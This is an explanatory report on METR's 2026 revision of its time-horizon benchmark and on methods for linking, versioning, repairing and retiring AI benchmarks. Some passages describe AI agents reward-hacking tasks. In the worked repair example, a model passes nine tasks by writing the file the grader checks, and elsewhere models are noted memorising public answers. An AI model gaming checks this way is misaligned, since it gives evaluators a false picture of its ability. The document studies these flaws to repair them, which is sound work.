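In January 2026, METR changed the tasks and the harness behind its chart of time horizons, and published enough detail for outsiders to follow what each change did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had introduced the method with 170 tasks in research and software engineering. A model's chance of success on a task is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR finds the h and β that best fit each model's successes and failures.

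For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long they take people, and 13 both. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or it was easy to reward-hack, so it gave up some comparability to close known loopholes.

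The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates for the best models less uncertain. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the original version. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, the software through which models use tools. METR also skipped models that were far from the best when released, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. It used the old harness to run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before their developer withdrew the models.

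The table shows how the time horizons of seven models changed.

| Model | Original version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

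These models stayed in the same order, but some of the gaps between them changed a lot. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the earlier one on the original tasks, but the two are nearly equal on the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's on the original tasks and is one and a half times as long on the new ones. Anyone who used the original chart to judge how much one release improved on another would have to revise that judgement.

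METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems. The intervals account for the variation that comes from drawing a new set of tasks, but about two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 came from the original set. The old and new estimates should therefore agree more closely than two independent estimates would.

### Testing the new harness separately

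METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both harnesses, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. For those three, METR has results, in minutes, for every combination of task set and harness.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
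|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness made almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, Inspect shortened GPT-4o's horizon by a third and o3's by a sixth, but lengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so chance alone is unlikely to explain their results. METR thinks the two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and other software around them.

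METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in version 1.1. The results on the new tasks support this for the three models it tested. But for GPT-4o on the old tasks, changing only the harness shortened the horizon about as much as changing only the tasks. This comparison was possible because METR tested each change separately, rather than only the two combined.

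### Why the long trend held and the recent one moved

METR summarises progress by the doubling time, the number of days it takes the best models' time horizon to double. The yearly growth in the table is a factor of 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Period | Doubling time, original version (days) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (days) | Yearly growth, original version | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
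|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 10-fold | 17-fold |

Estimated growth since 2023 is 26% faster under version 1.1, though METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. METR's figure is close to the 21% fall in doubling time, but that fall means 26% more doublings fit into the same period (165.3 divided by 130.8 is 1.26).

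The long trend barely moved, partly because both versions use some of the same estimates. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old ones with the new estimates for later models. These three models are the earliest points on the chart and largely determine the slope of the long trend. The horizon doubled about 12 times between 2019 and 2025, so a shift of less than one doubling at the recent end has little effect on the slope.

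The two versions of GPT-4 are the earliest points in the trend since 2023. Their estimates fell while those of the newest models rose, which made the line steeper. The horizon doubled 5.7 times from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, and 6.5 times on the new ones. The GPT-4 points lie nearer the middle of the long trend, so lowering them hardly changes its slope. The long series fits a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if its recent part has become steeper.

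The agreement between 195.8 and 196.5 days is therefore no evidence that the new tasks would have given the earliest models the same scores. METR says it cannot directly compare growth over the whole period.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and their results suggest why GPT-4's estimates moved so far. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, and all four GPT-4 estimates lie in that range. A small change in performance there can look like a large change in ability. Suppose a model succeeds on 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, with a steady decline in between on METR's logarithmic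 scale. Its horizon is about 8 minutes. If a new set of tasks lowers its success rate by 3 points throughout, the horizon falls to about three and a half minutes.

Some readers took the revision as news about AI. One summary in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a page on the forum LessWrong, singles out METR's faster estimates of progress as the most relevant part of the update. The estimates had become faster, but the models were the same as before. METR published the old and new series side by side, which lets readers separate the effect of the revision from progress in AI.

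### Corrections to version 1.1 and its successor

On March 3, about five weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR fixed a mistake in its analysis. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR still had the results of every attempt, so it could refit the curves without rerunning any models. METR reports that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The mistake applied to every model, but it tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so it had exaggerated progress.

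METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with version 1.1.

On November 20, METR published a successor by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and judged none useful. Tasks like these are harder to link to the old series. If every older model fails them completely, the zero scores don't show how far the older models are below the new ones. METR also has to keep the human grading constant.

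The trend in time horizons seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A constant error, such as one that multiplies every task's length by the same amount, cancels out of the trend but still affects comparisons with a fixed limit like one working day.

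### Splicing two scales together

METR gave the newer models new scores and kept the old scores for the three earliest. A team can also convert scores from one version of a test to the other, which is called linking. The simplest method comes from price statistics. When statisticians replace the basket of goods behind a price index, they price the old and new baskets in the same month. If the old index then stands at 150 and the new one starts at 100, they multiply the new one by a splice factor of 1.5 from that month on. If the new index stands at 104 a year later, the continuous index is 156.

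Suppose a bridge model scores 60% on an old test and 48% on a new version with a stricter grader. The splice factor is 60/48, or 1.25. A later model tested only on the new version, where it scores 56%, would get 70% on the old scale.

But the team could just as well have used the difference of 12 points, which would give the later model 68%. With another bridge model that scores 40% on the old test and 24% on the new one, it could draw a line through both:

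old score = 20 + 0.833 × new score

This line gives the later model 66.7%. The three answers are similar because the later model's score is close to the first bridge model's. For a model that scores 95% on the new version, the splice factor gives 119% on the old scale and the difference gives 107%, both impossible, while the line gives 99%.

The right method depends on the flaw. A multiplier is correct when the old test marked every answer to a share of the tasks wrong, and a fixed difference is correct when the old grader gave every model the same number of extra points. If the team doesn't know what kind of error it has removed, it needs bridge systems whose scores span the range to find out.

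It also has to choose which scale to keep. Converting the old scores to the new scale keeps the trend and removes the known error from its level. In this example, an old model's 50% would become 36% by the line above. A safety threshold set on the old scale would need converting too. Converting new scores to the old scale would continue the old series, as most people expect, but the later model's 70% would then be an estimate of what a faulty grader would have given it.

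Each conversion adds some uncertainty, which accumulates if a team changes its test often. If every splice factor has an independent error of about 3%, a series with four splices has an error of about 6% between its first part and its last.

### Shared tasks as anchors

Test-makers in education can rarely give a new exam to the pupils of ten years ago, so they repeat some of the old questions in the new exam, a method called shared-item equating. Scores on the repeated questions, or anchors, show how much ability has changed, and any remaining difference in scores comes from the difficulty of the other questions.

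Suppose an old model scored 62% on the old version of a benchmark and a new model scores 62% on the new version. On the 40 tasks that appear in both versions, the old model succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 65%. The new model is therefore probably better, and the new version is harder. With one attempt at each task, chance alone can easily move a score on 40 tasks by 8 points, so a careful team would use more shared tasks or repeat the attempts.

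METR's revision left the definitions of about 115 tasks unchanged. A team with a similar overlap and per-task results could use a withdrawn model's old attempts at the shared tasks to place that model on the new scale. The team would still have to account for any change of harness.

Anchors must represent the whole test. If a team keeps only its old coding tasks as anchors, a model that has improved mainly at coding will seem to have improved at everything. The anchors must also stay equally difficult over time. A published task may become easier because language models memorise it, much as the acid rain question became easier once the subject was in the news.

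Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor but has seen the anchors' answers, so it scores 70% on them instead of 60%. Equating will count the extra 10 points as improvement and overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks. This error then affects the converted score of every later model, including those that never saw the answers.

A team can test anchors by comparing published tasks with private ones. Prompts and solutions are public for about 15% of METR's tasks. Most models had similar horizons with or without these tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without them, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from five optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model is generally strong at optimisation, so METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.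 Those five tasks would have been a problem as anchors whether or not the model had trained on them.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, the statistical model that NAEP uses to score its surveys, can do the work of many separate conversions at once. In a common form, the chance that a system succeeds on a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a system whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

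A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. Not every system has to attempt every task, so two systems that never attempted the same task can be compared through other systems that share tasks with both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so somebody has to choose them. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

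The time-horizon formula has the same form, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes people. This helps readers understand the scale, but human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another re-analysis of METR's results, found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

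Researchers disagree about how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from models' performance on several benchmarks, found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and estimated that the time horizon doubles about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian found roughly the same linear relationship, except for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If they are right, raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

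### Joining dozens of benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an early language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it would predict 1.5% and 50%. The easy test barely separates the two models, while the hard one separates them clearly but could not tell GPT-4 from anything weaker.

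The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method depends on models with scores on several benchmarks. They estimate that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates with new models, uses the same approach on a different numerical scale.

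A repaired benchmark can enter such an index as a new test with its own difficulty and slope, as long as enough models have scores on it and on other tests. The index can then continue without a direct conversion from the old version. However, Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two nearly doubles its subject's weight in their method, and keeping both the old and repaired versions would have much the same effect.

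A single number for each model also hides its strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues fitted a line that converts capability into METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line fits well overall, with an R² of 0.85. The table compares its results for five models with the horizons METR originally measured.

| Model | Estimated capability | Horizon from the line (minutes) | Horizon METR measured (minutes) |
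|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

The line predicts half the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4 and about 30% more than the measured horizon for GPT-5. This may be partly because Ho and colleagues and METR tested the models with different settings. But Ho and colleagues also found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Most of METR's tasks concern software, so a line based on general capability would tend to understate Claude models' horizons. A team that replaced a retired coding test with a converted general score would introduce a similar error for every specialised model.

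### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index to judge whether its models are improving faster than before. One of its safety thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic reasons that if capabilities are not accelerating, AI cannot be causing an acceleration.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests appear in both the internal and public data. Anthropic calls the link between the two "sparse" and warns readers not to compare its scores with Epoch's. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help measure how capable the model was.

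Anthropic measured acceleration by dividing the recent slope of the index by its earlier slope. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models served as the turning point. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. To test this, it fitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also removed whole groups of benchmarks and models. The ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed those groups. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers, so it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

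Ho and colleagues had already found that a similar method of detecting acceleration often raises false alarms. In simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to decide when to investigate further.

METR has since used the index in an outside assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate from the index and adds that METR, without decisive evidence, thought AI had probably driven much of the gain. Outsiders can check little of this because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

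*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection to measuring acceleration this way. Benchmark results may show which model is better but not by how much. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 4, progress seems to be accelerating, since the gains are 1 and 2. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same models score 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. Both scales rank the models identically. Linking tests therefore preserves the order of the models more reliably than the pace of progress.

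### Old errors in a linked series

Linking can put scores on one scale, but it doesn't remove the tests' faults. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including error rates that put a ceiling on scores. Their formula assumes that a perfect model could reach 100%. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every answer and a model solves all the others. The model scores 70%, so with a slope of 1, the formula would place it only 0.85 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Other benchmarks can correct some of this underestimate, but only if they do not have similar faults.

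SWE-bench Verified was one of the 38 benchmarks, and OpenAI later found broken tasks and signs of memorised answers in it. Someone who finds such a problem can drop the benchmark or replace it with a repaired version, then refit the index in seconds. Comparing the index with and without the suspect benchmark shows how much the flaw matters. Anthropic made the same check by removing groups of benchmarks.

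Missing models are harder to deal with. GPT-3.5 and its predecessors still have only their original time horizons, and later improvements to METR's tasks cannot correct those unless somebody reruns the models or re-analyses their old attempts. When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, outside testers therefore have a deadline for rerunning it. METR retested the early version of GPT-4 in time, and the new estimate was one of the two that steepened the recent trend. Without those two estimates, METR would have had to start the new series at a later model or keep GPT-4's old scores, which were 1.5 and 2.4 times the new ones.

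## Rules for versions, repairs and retirement

An overlap run measures how far a repair shifts scores, but readers can use the result only if they know which version of the test produced each score. Many benchmarks now have written policies for handling the old release and its scores when somebody finds a flaw.

### Release manifests

A release manifest lists the exact version of every part of a test. *OSWorld 2.0* issues a new manifest for each correction under a new tag, a label that always points to the same files. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also makes corrections only in new releases.

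Maintainers still have to remember to change the label. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that search code for security holes, avoids this by naming each release with a hash of its contents. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the correct answers, the tested code or the prompts change, so correcting a single answer automatically creates a new version.

Buchanan and colleagues also recommend a fingerprint for every task. Readers could then see that 61 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks were the same in versions 2.0 and 2.1, and compare old and new agents on those tasks alone.

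A changed fingerprint does not show whether an edit matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in an answer file changes the fingerprint just as a new answer does. *WingBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for better wing designs, separates documentation corrections from evaluator changes. If its maintainers rebuild the software environment, the new one gets its own fingerprint and revision number.

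### When a repair needs a new number

Most software has a three-part version number, such as 2.1.3. Programmers raise the last part, the patch number, when they fix a bug without breaking anything for users. This convention works badly for benchmarks, because fixing a bug in the grader can make old scores incomparable with new ones.

CleverHans, a library of attacks on image classifiers, raises the first part of its version number when a bug fix changes benchmark results. Its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) says researchers should compare only results that share that first part. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), about a large collection of language tests, and *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, instead treat bug fixes or corrections as patches. Scores may therefore not be comparable even when only the last digit of the version number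 has changed.

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect harness. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, each task has a version such as 3-A. The number rises when a change, such as new data, prompts or scoring or a bug fix, could give the same model a different score. The letter changes when old commands might stop working. The whole package also has an ordinary three-part version number, described in the *Versioning and Changelog Policy*. A scorer fix counts only as a patch in that number, so anyone comparing scores needs the task's number.

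The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used harness, requires raising a task's version for "any breaking change" to its configuration and recording the change in the task's notes. A programmer who takes "breaking" to mean that old commands fail might not raise the version for a stricter grader, because the old commands would still run.

When the grader is itself a language model, updating the model should always count as a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares successive versions of models that mark essays and finds that all five updates significantly changed how harshly the model marked. Agreement with human markers improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

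A change log that lists repairs without mentioning comparability can also mislead. One release of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, changed the scoring criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, and the log listed the fixes without warning that they could affect comparisons with earlier scores. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old attempts, 77 results changed. Models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking. The maintainers handled later changes better. They published before-and-after tables for the banking tasks, and they now show results from versions 1 and 2 on separate pages with a warning not to compare them.

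### Criteria for retiring a benchmark

Version rules cover repairs, but some tests aren't worth repairing. *Deprecating Benchmarks*, by San Joaquin and colleagues, offers seven grounds for telling people to stop using all or part of a benchmark:

- Models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.
- Models have seen the answers.
- The mix of answers is lopsided, so that a model can do well by always giving the commonest one.
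- Too many of the reference answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- An assumption behind the test no longer holds.
- The meaning of its labels has shifted over time.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and expect precedents to build up as they do in case law. When the rest of the test is sound, they prefer partial deprecation, which means repairing or removing the faulty part. An obsolete task or a failed assumption usually calls for full deprecation.

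Whoever retires a benchmark should publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, an alternative and advice on interpreting old results. If the developers have abandoned the benchmark, a government agency or industry panel can retire it, but the developers should be able to appeal, for instance by offering to repair it.

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the idea with two imaginary reports about real flaws. The first concerns the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI's reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of the samples they examined. The report gives users six months' notice, from May to November 2025, says old results are not valid for comparison and recommends SWE-bench Verified. The second concerns the smaller SWE-bench Lite, where 4.3% of the problem descriptions contained the exact solution. That report gives three months' notice and tells users to recalculate old results without the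 faulty tasks.

Recalculating old scores is better where possible, because it saves part of the old series. Many results on the original SWE-bench could have been recalculated, since SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from that test. But recalculating requires a record of which tasks each model passed, not just a total.

A named replacement may also have faults. In February 2026, three months after the hypothetical November deadline, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified without a transition period. It later stopped recommending the next replacement too.

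### A worked repair record

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and its current release is 3-A. On June 10, an engineer finds that in 12 tasks the agent can write the file that the grader reads as proof of success. The maintainers search their saved transcripts. An older model passed 104 tasks (52.0%) and never used the loophole. The newest model passed 122 (61.0%), nine of them through the loophole.

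Removing those nine passes would lower the newest model's score to 56.5%, but it might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. The maintainers therefore rerun it on the 12 repaired tasks. It solves four of the nine without a shortcut, and its results on the other three do not change. Its corrected score is 58.5%, so its gain over the older model shrinks from 9 points to 6.5.

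The public record could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change log, June 24 | Release 4-A: repaired the grader for 12 tasks, which accepted a result file that agents could write themselves. Scores are not comparable with 3-A. |
| Old release | 3-A remains available with the same files and fingerprint. A warning about the loophole appears beside the download link and inside the download. |
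| Repaired release | 4-A contains the 12 new checks and no other changes. |
| Note on old scores | The loophole can add up to 6 points to a 3-A score. Corrected scores: newest model 58.5% (was 61.0%), older model 52.0% (unchanged). |
| End of the old series | Safety decisions use 4-A from June 24. New models receive scores on both releases until September 30, and only on 4-A after that. |

Under the Inspect Evals rules, the version number rises from 3 to 4 because scores can change, and the letter stays the same because old commands still work. San Joaquin and colleagues would call this a partial deprecation. The three months of double scoring give people time to convert charts and thresholds, but safety decisions should not rely on a grader its owners know agents can fool.

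*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, contains a real record of this kind. On October 23, 2026, its maintainers corrected the answer to a question about acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They rescored the stored replies of 28 models without rerunning them. In a second part of the test, where models receive the relevant rule, the maintainers marked the results for that question as unmeasured. Presumably the models had read the outdated rule, so changing the answer key could not make their replies valid.

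Under the comparison rule in *AusClinBench*, a score is comparable with others from the same version, or from a later version that only added models.

Maintainers should remove some old scores altogether. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 the maintainers removed every result for one agent because its file of worked examples contained questions from the test. They kept the scores of another agent, whose attempts had often gone ungraded, and marked them as a lower bound. The difference is reasonable because readers can still learn something from a lower bound, whereas a score from an agent that has seen the questions could be too high by any amount.

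### Patching the test environment separately

The loophole in the invented example misleads readers but endangers nobody. A security hole that lets an agent reach other computers can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, as Hugging Face discovered. A team should decide how soon to patch its environment based on the danger, and whether to give the test a new comparability number based on the effect on scores. If it puts a security patch and a task repair into one release, an urgent patch may wait while reviewers argue about the task, and nobody will know which change moved the scores.

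The team can immediately patch the machines that run the tasks, give the environment a new version number and leave the tasks unchanged. In a hacking test, the team must distinguish the machine that hosts the exercise from the target inside it, because the target's security hole is the task and closing it changes the test.

Developers often predict that a change to the environment or harness won't matter. Epoch AI, for example, describes several harness changes as "not expected to affect existing scores" in the change log for its own runs of *SWE-bench Verified*. Such a prediction may well be right, but a small overlap run can test it. Before looking at any results, the team decides how large a shift it can tolerate. It then runs a few models in both the new environment and a safely isolated copy of the old one, using some tasks that use the patched software and some chosen at random. Finally,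 it counts the results that changed in each direction.

Suppose three models attempt 100 tasks each, which makes 300 pairs of results. In 12 pairs the model passes only in the new environment, and in nine it passes only in the old one. The average score has risen by (12 − 9) / 300, or 1 point. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of changed results divided by the number of pairs:

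√(12 + 9) / 300 = 1.5 points

The patch could plausibly have done anything from lowering scores by 2 points to raising them by 4. That range is narrow enough for a team that tracks gains of 20 points, but too wide for one comparing two models a point apart. If results changed at the same rate, cutting the standard error to half a point would take about 2,800 pairs. Running the old environment twice also shows how many results change by chance. Liu cites earlier work on coding agents in which switching harnesses changed as many results as repeating the same configuration.

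An example in Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows how easily a team can read too much into such a check. GPT-4o beat the median human competitor in 10 of 22 machine-learning competitions (45.5%) under version 3-A and in 13 (59.1%) under 4-B. The guide attributes the rise to a longer time limit, but also warns that differences within the standard error are probably noise. Even if only three results changed, all for the better, chance alone would make three changes go the same way one time in four. The newer version also added settings for processors and memory, so even a real rise might not have come from the time limit.

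Environments can change between releases too. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on Microsoft's Business Central software, ties each task to a particular release, but later hotfixes can change the task's environment. Its maintainers rerun their task checks every week, which should catch a task that has stopped working but not one that has become slightly easier.

### Too many versions, too little money and biased owners

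Frequent repairs can leave a benchmark with so many versions that few models have been tested on the same one. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a test of machine learning for protecting power grids, reduces the problem by giving new version numbers only to the parts that change. Release 1.1.0 altered some of its data, but results on the unaffected part kept the label 1.0.0 and remained comparable. This works because the benchmark has no overall score. A single average would need a new version number whenever any part of it changed.

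A harder objection is that maintaining a benchmark takes time and money. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, which the researchers attribute to weak incentives and the time and money required. One developer had meant to maintain a benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. The researchers do not report comparability as a reason, so neglect and a lack of time and money better explain why these developers did not update their benchmarks. However, five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't represent the whole field.

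Some repairs need no new runs, as the rescored question in *AusClinBench* shows. When a repair does, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* lets teams either run the old models on the new version or run the new models on the old one. Running new models on the old version is often cheaper, but it preserves whatever flaw the new version removed. Maintainers can also state plainly how long they will provide support. *WirelessMathBench-XL* promises three years, while *WingBench* guarantees no particular period.

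A benchmark's owner might also change versions or retire the test when that favors its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its notice, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. OpenAI's published evidence of broken tasks is reason enough to retire the test, whatever the company's motive, but outsiders can't always check an owner's reasons so easily.

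Setting the conditions for a change in advance leaves less room for favouritism. *ROSE* (2026), a grader for database queries, uses the same language model to judge everyone's queries. The maintainers replace that model only if a candidate agrees better with experts on all four chosen measures. They keep old scores, labelled with the judge that produced them. The rule may delay a useful upgrade that improves only three of the measures, but it prevents the maintainers from picking a judge because they like the resulting ranking.

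### Whether users follow deprecation notices

The limited evidence on compliance suggests that a notice alone does not end a benchmark's use. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites earlier studies showing that datasets often remain in use after their owners withdraw them, even in peer-reviewed papers. Researchers may not know about the withdrawal. People also use different versions interchangeably when the versions have no distinct numbers.

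SWE-bench Verified likewise stayed in use after OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting scores on it. Epoch AI released an update to its version of the test 11 days after the request. A leaderboard run by the company Steel.dev still listed developers' self-reported scores in June 2026, although a leaderboard can keep old scores after developers stop producing new ones. Neither case shows what share of developers complied. Epoch AI also had good reason to continue, because its version removes the later project history from which a model could copy the answer.

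San Joaquin and colleagues want someone to enforce retirement. Conferences could discourage papers that rely on retired tests, and the European Union's AI Office could publish a list and require companies to update their model cards. A simpler measure is to put the notice where people download the data. Liu proposes adding a machine-readable file of known errors to the download, so that every copy includes the warning. People who downloaded the data earlier would still need a direct message.
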